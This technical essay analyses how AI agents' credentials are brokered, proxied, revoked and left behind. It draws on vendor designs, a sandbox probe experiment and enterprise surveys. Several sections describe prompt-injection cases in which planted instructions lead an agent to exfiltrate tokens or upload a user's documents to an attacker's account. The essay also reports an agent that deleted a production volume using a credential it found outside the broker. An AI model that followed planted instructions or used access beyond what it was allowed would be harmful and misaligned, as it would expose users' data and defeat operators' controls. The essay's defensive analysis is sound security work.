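Hartman's draft is an individual submission and has no standing as a standard. In late August 2026 the IETF's records listed only the first version, from March, which was due to expire on 30 September. No successor seems to have appeared. Sweeney's separate individual draft, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026), describes Hartman's design as the closest to its own and adds rules for agents that pass authority to other agents. An IETF working group has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026). Hartman regards that work as covering how agents prove their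 identity, and his own as covering what happens to credentials afterwards.

### Whether the proxy should come first

Hartman recommends minting wherever a service supports it, with the proxy as a fallback. Posta (2026), in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues that most companies should reverse this order. His company sells such a proxy, built on the agentgateway software, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

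Posta objects mainly that minting depends on DPoP to make a stolen token useless, and few services check for it. Without DPoP, a minted token is a short-lived bearer token in the memory of an agent that may give it away. Posta points out that an agent might do this without an attacker, by sending its key to someone else along with a request for help.

He also argues that many services can't issue a token on request. GitHub, Slack and Salesforce, for example, require each user's approval, so the gateway has to store the resulting tokens, much as Auth0's token vault does. In agentgateway, the user signs in when the agent first connects. The agent's first call to GitHub fails and returns a link. The user approves access there, and the gateway stores GitHub's token under that user's name. It adds the token to that user's later requests, and the agent receives only GitHub's replies.

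Posta is right about personal accounts at outside services, but his case is weaker for cloud platforms, which have issued short-lived tokens on a large scale for years. GitHub also issues registered apps short-lived tokens that work only on chosen repositories. Posta and Hartman disagree less than they seem to, because Hartman would also use a proxy for a service that can't issue short-lived tokens.

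A better reason to prefer a proxy for agents is that it handles every request and can refuse one. Once a broker issues a token, the agent uses it directly with the service, and the broker doesn't monitor what the agent does. Hartman lists this visibility as a strength of the proxy but gives more weight to its drawbacks. All the traffic has to pass through the proxy, and someone has to add support for each service's request format.

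### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic also decided to keep credentials away from its agents, but for a different reason. Its Managed Agents service runs long tasks for customers on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an early version kept the credentials in the same container as the harness, the session's records and the code that Claude wrote. An attacker then only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens found there, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

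Anthropic calls narrower tokens an obvious mitigation, but argues that choosing a token's scope means assuming what Claude can't do with it, and that such assumptions become less safe as models improve. For example, an engineer might consider a token harmless because it can only read build logs, but a later model could find a password in the logs and use it. Anthropic therefore moved the harness out of the container and put the tokens where code in the sandbox can't reach them.

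Hiding tokens from the model is worthwhile, but narrow scopes are still just as necessary. If a model can do something unexpected with a limited token, it can probably do the same through a proxy that adds that token to its requests. For example, a model that can read build logs through a proxy will find the same password in them as a model that holds the token. Hiding the token mainly prevents someone from using it elsewhere or after the session has ended.

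Managed Agents hides tokens in two ways. For tools that Claude calls through MCP, Anthropic keeps the users' OAuth tokens in a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy receives a token for the session, fetches the right credential from the vault and calls the service. The credential doesn't reach the harness either. For git, Anthropic uses the customer's token to copy the repository into the sandbox at the start, and says it then wires the token "into the local git remote".

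That phrase leaves open whether the token is stored where the agent can read it. A git remote is the saved address of a repository on another machine. Some developers write a token into the address, and git then keeps it as plain text in a file that any command in the sandbox can read. If Anthropic did this, planted instructions could lead the agent to copy the token from that file.

Anthropic's current manual page, *Accessing GitHub*, explains that the service clones and pushes with the token, that its API never returns the token, and that a customer can replace the token during a session, but it doesn't explain how the service keeps the token from code in the sandbox. *Managed Agents*, a more detailed guide, does explain this. The guide circulates in a public software package and appears to be a copy of Anthropic's instructions for developers. According to the guide, the token never enters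 the container. Git's requests go to a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they leave the sandbox. This agrees with Anthropic's claim that the sandbox can't reach any tokens, so it is probably correct, but a statement in the official manual would serve customers better.

Whether the agent should hold the token matters because the token may give broad access. For private repositories, the manual specifies GitHub's "repo" scope, which covers every repository the user can change on GitHub's older tokens. The guide instead describes GitHub's newer tokens, which a customer can limit to reading and writing the contents of chosen repositories.

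### Proxies for git and for other services

Anthropic had earlier built a git proxy for Claude Code on the web, which runs the coding agent on the company's servers. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the sandbox, git logs in to the proxy from inside the sandbox with a limited credential made for that purpose. The proxy checks the credential and the push, for example to confirm that the push goes only to the session's set branch, and then adds the real GitHub token. Permission to push only to a set branch is almost exactly what the agent needs in the staging example.

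*Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) describes a more general design in Google's agent service. The agent sets its GitHub token to the word "dummy", which GitHub's command-line tool accepts. A proxy intercepts requests to GitHub's addresses and replaces the dummy with the real token. Docker does something similar on the user's computer, where the sandbox holds only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. A proxy that only replaces a header can serve many services with little extra work, but it can't check whether a push goes to the right branch. Anthropic's proxy can, because its engineers designed it for git.

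Managed Agents now offers placeholders for other services. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, a customer stores an API key in the vault with a variable name and a list of domains. The sandbox gets a placeholder in that variable, and Anthropic's network adds the real key only to requests to the listed domains. If the customer changes the key, running sessions use the new one from their next request.

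Anthropic notes that this works with most command-line tools that send their key in a web request. It wouldn't work so simply for AWS, whose tools use the key to sign requests. They would sign with the placeholder, so the proxy would have to sign each request again. A PostgreSQL login doesn't travel in a web request, so the staging database needs something like the separate tool server in HashiCorp's pattern.

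A careless setting can also undo the protection. Anthropic's reference manual describes an "unrestricted" option, which adds the real key to requests for any host that the sandbox's network rules permit. If the customer has also left the network open, a planted instruction could lead the agent to send the placeholder to an attacker's server. Anthropic's network would presumably add the real key on the way, so the attacker would get a key that the agent never saw.

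### The Corvic experiment

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a proxy of this kind protects its secrets. They work for Corvic AI and tested the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, in their own account.

On 27 September 2026 they ran Python code in the product's sandbox. They gave the code access to one outside service at a time through a connector, a stored record of the service's address, its key and how to send that key. One connector was for GitHub and the other for FRED, an economic data service from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

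The researchers prepared 16 probes and wrote down the expected result of each before running it. The code searched for keys in its environment variables, in 12 places where programs usually store them, and in the GitHub request it was about to send. It tried the local addresses from which cloud servers get credentials. It also called echo services, which return whatever they receive and so would have revealed a key sent to the wrong place. Finally, it called OpenAI's API, for which it had no connector.

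All 16 probes had the expected security outcome. GitHub accepted a request and returned the account's identity, although the code supplied no credential. The code found no keys, the echo services returned none, and OpenAI replied that authentication was missing. The requests for cloud credentials timed out.

The FRED connector, however, failed to authenticate. Corvic had set it to send the key in the Authorization header, but FRED requires the key in the web address and replied that the key was missing. The researchers scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it kept its secret, so this failure doesn't count against the 16. They report it as evidence that storing a key safely doesn't ensure the proxy will send it correctly. Fixing such a failure is also an example of the maintenance Hartman expects a proxy to need.

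The failure weakens the FRED half of the experiment more than the researchers acknowledge. As they explain, the absence of a key elsewhere means little unless an authorized request succeeds in the same setup. Nothing in the FRED run showed that the proxy was adding a key at all, so it isn't surprising that the echo services didn't receive one. The GitHub run is much more convincing, because the proxy added the token for GitHub that day and for none of the few other sites the code tried.

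Kenney and colleagues say they didn't test redirects, which might carry a key from an approved site to another one. They also didn't test what happens when an attacker controls an approved site. Their searches could have missed keys in unfamiliar formats. They didn't measure how well the system resists prompt injection, and they consider a standard benchmark for this the most valuable next step.

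They instead judged how much a vault of this kind reduces eight threats. Each score is likelihood multiplied by impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a key in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
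| Thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Wrongly configured connector | 9 | 6 |

These are opinions from the product's makers, so the large reductions deserve some caution. The high remaining scores for excessive permissions and prompt injection are more persuasive, because a seller has little reason to exaggerate them. The researchers explain that a vault doesn't narrow what a token permits, and that prompt injection targets the agent's choice of action, whether or not the agent holds the secret.

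### Harmful requests with a hidden key

The PocketOS accident would still have happened if the company had kept its Railway token in a proxy that served the agent. The agent would have sent the same command to delete the volume, the proxy would have added the token, and Railway would have deleted the data.

If the user has an SSH agent running, Docker makes it available inside its sandboxes. A misled coding agent could then use the user's keys to log in to any system that accepts them, though it could not copy the keys.

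A proxy can prevent such actions only if it examines what each request would do. NVIDIA's *Set Up a Sandbox of Claude Code with a Custom GitHub Policy* describes a simple proxy of this kind that lets Claude Code read from GitHub's API but refuses write requests. In the example, after the proxy blocks an attempt to add a file, Claude reads the log and correctly reports that the network policy, not the token's permissions, caused the refusal.

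NVIDIA's rule relies on GitHub using different types of web request for reading and writing. It would be little use with the interface used to delete PocketOS's data, which names the operation in the body of the request. The proxy would have to read the body and recognise `volumeDelete` as dangerous. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the destination, path and contents of each request, and requiring a person's approval for deletions and bulk exports. Such checks take much more work than replacing a header, and someone has to set them up for every service the agent uses.

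### Going around the broker

An agent can also avoid the broker by using a credential it finds elsewhere, as the one at PocketOS did. Hartman recommends that the network block direct connections to any service the broker handles, because a compromised agent won't use the broker unless it has to. He also recommends comparing each service's logs with the broker's to find requests the broker didn't authorize.

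Blocking direct connections doesn't help if the stolen data goes to a destination the company has approved. Anthropic has described such a case in Claude Cowork. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's documents to Anthropic's own service, which the sandbox allows because the agent can't work without it. The upload used a key the attacker had supplied, so the documents went to the attacker's account. The attack didn't require any of the user's credentials, so hiding them from the agent would not have stopped it.

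A proxy could block this attack by removing any credential that the agent supplies and adding only the user's own. Docker's proxy, however, leaves the agent's credentials in place when a program sends an unencrypted web request. Removing the agent's credentials would also make a token that the agent found on disk useless, provided that all traffic went through the proxy. It would not stop an agent from publishing data under the user's own account, for example by pushing customer records to a public repository that it has permission to change.

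### The broker as a target

A broker gathers secrets that were previously spread over many machines into one place. Posta acknowledges this about his own design, writing, "We didn't eliminate the credentials." In that design, one database holds every user's tokens for GitHub, Slack and other services.

Hartman's main example of this danger is LiteLLM, a gateway that passes companies' requests to many AI model providers and holds a key for each. In March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM packages on PyPI, the public library of Python software. According to Hartman, who cites LiteLLM's security notice, the code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, model providers' keys and database passwords from machines running the affected versions.

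The size of the loss is much less certain. Hartman repeats an estimate of more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and about 500,000 corporate identities, but he doesn't explain who made it or what counts as an identity. His draft attributes these losses to TeamPCP's campaign, of which LiteLLM was only one part.

The attack supports Hartman's case only in part. A company that kept dozens of keys in one gateway could lose them all at once. But the malicious code also took any other credentials it found on each machine, and a broker would have helped by leaving fewer of them on developers' laptops. The broker would still be exposed to the same kind of attack, because it is also built from other people's software. Hartman lists a malicious package among the ways to take over his credential delivery point.

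To protect that program, Hartman would restrict its network access, remove its command shell and have it erase each key from memory immediately after use. Posta's company encrypts the stored tokens and keeps the master key in a separate service. Another program must authorize each decryption, so someone who copies the database can't read the tokens. An attacker who controls the running gateway could still try to have tokens decrypted one at a time, but only while they remain in the system.

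A company can also give the broker fewer secrets. Hartman recommends replacing long-lived cloud credentials with tokens obtained through workload identity, and a broker that does this has no permanent cloud key for an attacker to steal. Posta's gateway can't do the same for a user's GitHub or Slack account, so it has to keep the tokens for those accounts in its database.

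## What destroying the work environment revokes

A company that runs each agent job in a fresh container can delete the container afterwards, along with any credentials stored in it. Philogene (2026) recommends this in *How to Run Claude Code and Cursor Agents Against Real Infrastructure*, and says that at the end of the task "the environment is destroyed and the token dies with it". He runs Qovery, which sells such environments. His claim is true of some credentials, but a copy of others taken before the deletion keeps working, sometimes for years.

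The claim treats three different events as one:

- **Erasing a copy** removes the secret from one place, such as the container's disk. Copies elsewhere still work.
- **Ending the identity** stops the environment from obtaining more credentials. The ones it already obtained may still work.
- **Invalidating the credential** makes the service that accepts it refuse every copy.

Deleting a container erases the copies of a credential inside it and often ends the container's identity too. But a copy that has already been stolen or written to a log outside the container works until the credential is invalidated.

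Suppose the staging agent runs in its own Kubernetes pod and gets several credentials at 14:00, each valid for 60 minutes. A malicious package copies them all at 14:05, and the company deletes the pod at 14:10. How long the attacker can keep using each credential depends on the service that accepts it.

### Kubernetes tokens

Kubernetes ties the token in a pod to that pod. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the token contains the pod's name and unique ID, and the cluster's API server looks up the pod whenever it receives the token. If the pod no longer exists, the server refuses the token. If the deletion stalls, perhaps because another program still has to clean up, the server refuses the token starting 60 seconds after the recorded deletion time. Creating a new pod with the same name doesn't make the token valid again, because the new pod has a different ID.

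Other services get this protection only if they check the token with the cluster through the TokenReview interface. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the stolen token until it expires at 15:00.

HashiCorp warns that Vault's JWT login method accepts a deleted pod's token until the token expires, and the access a thief gains with it can last even longer. A thief who logs in to Vault at 14:59, just before the stolen token expires, gets a new Vault token. If the thief immediately uses the new token to request a one-hour database login, that login works until almost 16:00, nearly two hours after the company deleted the pod.

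Philogene's sample configuration specifies a one-hour token with the audience "agent-env-api". The name suggests a service other than the cluster's API server, so whether the token stops working when its pod is deleted depends on how that service checks it. A service that checked only the signature and expiry could keep accepting a stolen copy of one of Kubernetes' default one-year tokens for months after the pod was deleted.

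An operator can't revoke these tokens individually, because Kubernetes keeps no central record of the tokens it issues. Deleting and re-creating the service account invalidates all of its tokens, including those of any other job that shares the account. Doing so has no effect on a service that never contacts the cluster.

### Vault leases

Deleting the pod doesn't revoke anything in Vault. The agent's Vault token and the leases created with it stay valid until they expire or someone revokes the token. When either happens, Vault deletes the agent's login from the staging database, and the stolen password stops working. According to HashiCorp, if Vault had created AWS access keys for the agent, it would also delete them at AWS.

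A client can also use its Vault token to create child tokens. HashiCorp's *Token authentication* explains that revoking a token revokes all the tokens beneath it, but that a token obtained by logging in has no parent. If the thief used the stolen pod identity to log in separately, revoking the agent's token would not revoke the thief's token or database login. An operator who suspects this can revoke every token issued through that login method, which HashiCorp describes as a "break glass" procedure. This also cuts off every other program that logged in the same way.

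Some programs revoke their own credentials. Spring's Java library revokes its Vault token and renewable leases when the application shuts down. According to the manual, valid credentials remain active after shutdown if a developer turns this feature off.

Deleting the agent's container does even less to revoke a database password kept outside it. In HashiCorp's pattern, for example, a separate tool server holds the password. That server keeps running and could keep renewing the password's lease after the job is gone, so the teardown has to include the server.

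### Temporary AWS credentials

AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Enhances Detection of EC2 Instance Credential Exfiltration* describes a demonstration in which an engineer took the temporary credentials that one AWS server had obtained from its metadata service. He used them on a server in an unrelated AWS account to list the contents of a private storage folder. AWS's monitoring service raised a high-severity alert shortly afterwards but didn't block the request.

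The original server was still running during this test. For a real theft, AWS suggests terminating the compromised server so that the attacker can't renew the credentials when they expire. The stolen credentials therefore remain valid after termination until they expire, which can take up to six hours.

Temporary AWS credentials prove an identity until they expire, but AWS evaluates that identity's permissions on every request. An operator can remove those permissions before the credentials expire, and later requests will then pass authentication but fail authorization. Two AWS pages describe this mechanism in terms that appear to conflict. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that the credentials "cannot be revoked", while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says operators can revoke them.

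AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a console button that adds a rule to a role. The rule refuses all requests from sessions that began before the button was clicked or up to about 30 seconds after, which allows time for the rule to spread through AWS's systems. Sessions that start later work normally, so the rule doesn't stop a thief who can still start new ones.

The rule also affects everyone else who uses the role. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that a legitimate program may keep failing for hours because it doesn't look for new credentials until the old ones are close to expiry. An operator can avoid this by denying access to one session only, provided the company gave each agent's session its own name or source identity.

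### GitHub tokens and static keys

An app registered with GitHub gets installation tokens, which expire after one hour according to HexDocs' *GitHub.Apps*, a reproduction of GitHub's API reference. By default, each token works on every repository that the app's installation can access.

Deleting the agent's container doesn't revoke the token, but GitHub (2020) introduced a way to revoke a token before it expires. The request must include the token it revokes, according to *Revoke an installation access token*, Qodex's copy of the instructions. If the company deletes the container first and has no other copy of the token, it can no longer make this request, and the thief's copy works until 15:00. The harness or broker that obtained the token should keep a copy until it has revoked the token.

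A static API key has no expiry time, so a stolen copy still works after the container is deleted, until someone replaces or deletes the key at the service. On AWS, even that may not be enough. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* explains that temporary sessions created with a user's key keep their access after the company deactivates the key, until the sessions expire or someone reduces that user's permissions.

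### The remaining life of a stolen copy

The table shows how much longer each copy works after 14:10. The AWS row is for a role that the agent assumed itself, where credentials last one hour by default. It doesn't cover credentials from a server's metadata service, which are exempt from the session limit set on the role, according to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*. A stolen copy of these could have nearly six hours left.

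| Credential | If the company only deletes the pod | If it also revokes the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes token, where the service checks with the cluster | About a minute at most | No further step needed |
| Kubernetes token, where the service checks only signature and expiry | 50 minutes | Still 50 minutes, unless that service blocks the token |
| Database login from Vault | 50 minutes | Until Vault deletes the login, normally seconds |
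| AWS role session | 50 minutes | Up to a few minutes |
| GitHub App installation token | 50 minutes | None |
| Static API key | No limit | Until the service stops accepting the old key |

Deleting the work environment is enough to make a stolen copy of the credential stop working promptly in only one of the six cases. The figure for the database login assumes the thief has only the password. A thief who also has the agent's Vault token could renew the lease or request another login.

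### The order of a teardown

A company can close most of these gaps by revoking credentials before it deletes the environment. If the agent is misbehaving, an operator should first cut off the container's network access. The rest of the teardown then goes as follows:

1. Stop new issuance. The operator disables the identity that the environment uses to request credentials and stops any program that renews them. Otherwise the agent or a thief could replace each credential as soon as the operator revoked it.
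2. Revoke what the environment already has, including Vault tokens, role sessions and GitHub tokens. Vault's audit log contains the lease IDs, so the operator doesn't need to search the container for them.
3. Confirm the result at the service. The operator can check that the temporary login is gone from the database, or send a harmless request with the old credential and make sure the service refuses it.
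4. Delete the container, its storage volumes and any snapshots. This step comes late because the container may hold the only copy of a token that the operator needs for revocation, or evidence of what happened.
5. Keep the audit log, somewhere the agent could never write to it. Investigators may need it months later to find out what a stolen credential did.

For the staging job, the commands might be these:

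```sh
kubectl delete serviceaccount agent-job-41
vault token revoke -accessor "$ACCESSOR"
psql staging -c "SELECT 1 FROM pg_roles WHERE rolname = 'agent-7f3a'"
kubectl delete pod agent-job-41
kubectl delete pvc agent-job-41
```

The first command deletes a service account that the company created only for this job. If Vault checks with the cluster, the pod's token then can't start new Vault sessions. The second uses an accessor, a reference that lets an operator revoke a Vault token without having the token itself. The database query should return no rows. The last two commands delete the pod and its storage.

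Stopping issuance can take longer than it appears. On AWS, an operator might try to stop it by giving the server a different role. In tests by Uptycs, a security company, the original role's credentials could persist for up to 54 minutes after the swap. Stopping the server and starting it again forced the credentials to change, but rebooting it did not.

In Philogene's similar emergency procedure, the operator first removes the role's trust policy, or its equivalent on other clouds, then changes the token's audience, deletes the namespace, destroys the environment and reviews the log. He is right to stop issuance first. But an AWS trust policy only determines who may start a session, so removing it leaves existing sessions working. No later step in his list reliably ends them, though a table elsewhere in his article mentions adding a rule that denies access, which would do so.

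He also sets companies a useful target of being able to invalidate all of an agent's credentials in under a minute. They may not always meet it on AWS, where permission changes may take a few minutes to apply.

### Crashes and unreachable services

A teardown that runs inside the environment fails if the environment crashes first. Spring's library can't revoke its leases after its program has stopped. A GitHub token can't be revoked afterwards either if its only copy was in the container.

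A crash may not end the pod's identity either, because Kubernetes ties the token to the pod's record in the cluster, and that record can remain after the program has stopped. A separate program outside the work environment should therefore watch for crashed jobs and run the teardown, using a list of issued credentials that is also stored outside.

Revocation can also fail because a service is unreachable. If the staging database is down when Vault tries to delete the agent's login, the login will still exist when the database comes back, and Vault has to try again. If Vault is down, an operator can't use it to revoke anything, but a database administrator could still delete the login by hand.

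A short TTL is the fallback in these cases because it doesn't depend on a successful teardown. If the credentials in the example had lasted 15 minutes, the thief would have had five minutes left at 14:10, even if every revocation attempt had failed. With a 60-minute lifetime, the thief would have had 50 minutes left.

Relying on expiry works only if the service that accepts the credential enforces it. PostgreSQL enforces the expiry date of the agent's password, but only when a program connects, so a connection that is already open can continue past that date. An ordinary AWS access key has no expiry date. When Vault issues one, the lease's TTL only sets when Vault is due to delete the key, and if Vault can't reach AWS then, the key keeps working. Temporary AWS credentials are safer for an agent because AWS enforces their expiry.

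### What the deletion leaves behind

Even a complete teardown doesn't remove everything the agent produced. The following can survive the container:

- Snapshots and backups of its disk, which contain whatever credential files were there at the time.
- Logs. A command may have printed a secret, and logging software often copies its output to another server. The model provider may also have received the secret as part of the agent's conversation.
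- Caches. AWS's command-line tool saves temporary credentials in the user's home directory until they expire. If that directory is on a shared volume, the saved copy outlasts the container.
- Code that the agent pushed. A key in a commit remains in the repository's history even if a later commit removes it. Philogene warns that an agent with access to real customer data may also write some of it into test files.
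- The agent's saved memory and instruction files. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads these each time it starts, so a planted instruction that gets into them can act again in a later session, with that session's new credentials.
- Accounts and keys that the agent created.

New accounts and keys are the most serious of these because they can give an attacker access even after the company has revoked everything it issued. AWS notes that an attacker with a server's credentials might be able to create new users or roles if the server's role allows it. Revoking that role's sessions wouldn't affect a new user, because the revocation applies only to temporary credentials from the role. In Kubernetes, an agent with enough permissions could create a service account token that never expires. The token would keep working after the pod was deleted, until someone deleted the stored object that contains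 it.

The best protection is to prevent agents from creating identities. If a job requires agents to create them, the teardown should include a search of the cloud provider's and cluster's audit logs for everything the agent created. Vault's log isn't enough, because it doesn't record accounts the agent creates directly in AWS.

### Claude Cowork's session token

Revocation is much easier when the environment has its own credential. When several jobs share an identity, revoking it can stop them all, so an operator may hesitate to do that on suspicion alone.

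Claude Cowork avoids this problem by running code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and keeping the user's own credentials outside it, in the computer's keychain (its built-in password store). The virtual machine gets the limited session token mentioned earlier, and revoking that token doesn't sign the user out.

After the attack in which Cowork uploaded a user's documents with an attacker's key, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects requests made with an attacker's key. Anthropic put the proxy there because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs.

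For the same reason, the proxy can't protect a copy of the session token that has left the virtual machine. Such a copy could presumably be used from another computer, where there is no proxy, until it expired or someone revoked it. Anthropic's article doesn't give the token's lifetime or mention whether closing a session revokes it automatically. A separate token is easy to revoke, but the product still has to revoke it at the end of each session.

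### Agents that nobody shuts down

All of this depends on someone ending the job. Two security companies report that many agents fall out of use and keep their credentials. Most of these are assistants and automated workflows that employees set up on a platform, rather than coding agents in temporary containers. The platform stores the credentials in the agent's configuration and may not need a running container between uses, so there may be no environment to destroy.

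Token Security's chief executive, Apelblat, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots his company examined had never been used but still had live credentials. He also says 51% of the chatbots' actions on outside services relied on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. He blames convenience, since a fixed key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working and the person setting up the agent often isn't an engineer. The interview gives neither the number of chatbots nor the method, so readers can't tell how widely these percentages apply.

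Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that Arrakis Security's study covered thousands of agents in customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Arrakis measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run.

| Finding by Arrakis | Share |
|---|---|
| Enabled agents that had not run in 60 days | About 76% |
| Agents that had not run in 180 days | 44% |
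| Agents with at least one unsecured trigger | 22.9% |
| Agents with never-expiring keys or tokens in their configuration | 19% |

The 60-day figure probably overstates the number of abandoned agents, because some agents run only once a quarter and would count as inactive for part of every cycle. A quarterly schedule can't explain 180 days without a run, so the 44% is better evidence of neglect.

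An attacker can benefit from a dormant agent's credentials without stealing them. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent without verifying who sent the request. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could run the agent with whatever access its stored credentials allowed.

Both companies sell products that find or control such agents, and neither sample is random. Arrakis studied its own customers, and a few large ones could account for many of the "thousands". The two headline percentages also measure different things, because a chatbot that nobody ever used differs from a workflow that ran until last spring. The studies still make it plausible that forgotten credentials are common, and Arrakis's chief executive gives a believable explanation, that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". They don't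 show how often attackers have exploited dormant agents.

Kubernetes has partly solved a similar problem. Older versions automatically created service account tokens that never expired. Kubernetes now marks such a token as invalid after a year without use and deletes it after another unused year. In between, an administrator can restore the token by removing a label, so invalidating one that is still needed does little lasting damage. A company could similarly disable an agent's credentials after a set period without a run. The period would have to be longer than the normal gap between the agent's runs, but for most agents it could be far shorter than a year.

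## What surveys show about enterprise concern

The studies of forgotten agents examined systems that were already running. Most other figures about companies and their agents come from asking people questions, and headlines often mix four kinds of information:

- worry, or how much harm people expect from agents
- reported practice, or what people say their company does, such as leaving an agent's access in place after a task
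- reported incidents, or what people say has gone wrong
- measured incidents, which investigators have confirmed from logs or compromised machines

A high percentage of worried developers is weak evidence of how often agents do harm, because developers may worry without having had an incident, and those whose companies have had one may not know whether an agent caused it.

### A readers' poll with four choices

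SecureAuth's *2026* (2026) cites a widely repeated figure that 48% of cybersecurity professionals believe agents and autonomous systems will become the primary targets of attack this year. Kiteworks' *Agentic AI* makes a stronger claim, that nearly half of them consider agentic AI "the single most dangerous attack vector". Both companies sell products for controlling what agents can reach.

The figure comes from a January 2026 reader poll by Dark Reading, a security news site. Readers chose which of four developments was most likely in 2026.

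| Option | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Attacks on or through agentic AI | 48% |
| Advanced deepfake threats | 29% |
| Company boards making cyber risk a priority | 13% |
| Adoption of passwordless login | 10% |

The poll asked readers what was likely rather than what was dangerous. Only two of its four options are threats, and a reader who thought ransomware was the greatest danger could not say so. Dark Reading used the four most common predictions that experts had sent to its reporters in December, according to the passage quoted in OODA Loop's *2026* (2026). SecureAuth's chief executive contributed to the site's coverage of those predictions, and his company now cites the poll as confirming them.

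The voters also chose to take part, and neither SecureAuth nor Kiteworks says how many there were. The poll does suggest that these readers expected attacks involving agents more than they expected deepfakes. That lead can disappear when respondents are given a different list of threats. Bitdefender, another security company, surveyed more than 1,200 professionals in six countries, and 45% named internal AI systems and language models as a primary concern, while 44% named cloud systems, according to SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches*.

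### What Darktrace counted as concern

Darktrace, which sells software for detecting attacks, surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries online in October and November 2025. In February 2026 it announced that 76% of security professionals were worried about AI agents, but in March it announced, from the same survey, that 92% were concerned.

For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), Darktrace asked people how concerned they were about the security implications of several AI technologies in their organisation. When asked about agents, 15% were extremely concerned, 30% very concerned and 32% moderately concerned. The chart labels another 16% "Not".

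| Answers counted as concern | Total | Darktrace's headline |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very | 45% | None for the whole sample |
| Extremely, very or moderately | 77% | 76% |
| All of these and "Not" | 93% | 92% |

Rounding would explain the one-point differences. On these numbers, Darktrace can reach 92% only by including the people labelled "Not". The label may be short for "not very concerned", since the four answers leave out 7% of people, some of whom may have chosen "not at all". Someone who is not very concerned is perhaps a little concerned, but few readers of the headline would expect Darktrace to include that person in the 92%.

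A labelling error is also possible, because the report's front page puts the same caption about agents under both 92% and 87%. Darktrace's *Over Three-Quarters of Security Professionals Concerned About AI Agent Risk* (2026), the press release with the 76% figure, gives 87% as the share who say AI is increasing the number of attacks and 92% as the share who say AI-powered threats are driving upgrades to their defences. The charts for individual industries put the share "extremely or very concerned" about agents at between 66% and 87%, but the figure for the whole sample is 45%, so the charts probably also count people who are moderately concerned.

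In autumn 2025, 44% of the survey's respondents were extremely or very concerned about tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT, and 45% were as concerned about agents. The ability of agents to act on other systems seems to have added little to these professionals' general worry about AI at work. Executives were slightly more concerned about agents, at 47%.

### What employees say agents can reach

Questions about practice are more informative, because people answer them from experience. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 full-time employees at American firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers or engineers. They answered online between 26 May and 3 June 2026. 1Password, which sells password managers and access-control tools, paid for the survey.

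In the survey, 71% said that agents at their company have access to sensitive data, such as customer information or personnel records. Among developers, 40% said they give agents persistent access to systems or credentials, which 1Password defines as access that nobody revokes when the task ends. In the staging example, that would mean leaving the agent's database login in place after the developer fixed the test.

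The 71% figure is plausible but broad. An agent that answers customers' questions needs customer data, so access alone isn't a fault. The 40% figure is closer to measuring a real weakness, but it doesn't distinguish a permanent login to one test table from a permanent administrator's key.

Atwell also reports that agents reach unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and that they access about twice as much data as the company permits. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* repeats the second claim in terms of how much data agents "touched". But the chart behind the claim compares the types of data agents are allowed to access with the types they can access in practice. It doesn't measure how much data any agent read. The respondents were also poorly placed to know, since 71% reported gaps in their company's view of which agents use credentials. Atwell acknowledges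 that nobody can offer more than a best guess.

1Password also asked how people handle secrets themselves and let them choose several answers.

| How respondents handle secrets | IT and security | Developers and engineers |
|---|---|---|
| In a dedicated secrets manager or vault | 64% | 57% |
| In an environment file | 34% | 27% |
| In plain text in a remote code repository | 30% | 22% |
| Written directly into code or configuration files | 26% | 24% |
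| Shared by Slack, email or another messaging tool | 27% | 20% |

Atwell's summary emphasizes developers, but IT and security staff reported each unsafe habit in the table at a higher rate. They may handle more secrets, or they may have ticked more boxes in general, since they also reported more use of vaults. Either way, having a vault doesn't stop people from keeping copies of secrets elsewhere. Overall, 64% of respondents combined safe and unsafe methods, so an agent could find plenty of secrets on a laptop even at a company with a good vault.

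### The SANS rotation figures

Rotating a credential means replacing it so that old copies stop working. In March 2026, the SANS Institute published survey results on rotation from more than 500 security professionals, 85% of them in the United States. News sites and vendors have since repeated that 92% of organisations fail to rotate machine credentials every 90 days.

According to Greene (2026) in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, only 8% of organisations rotate more than three-quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days, and 59% rotate fewer than half. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* adds that 15% don't know. If these answers don't overlap, about 18% of organisations rotate between half and three-quarters.

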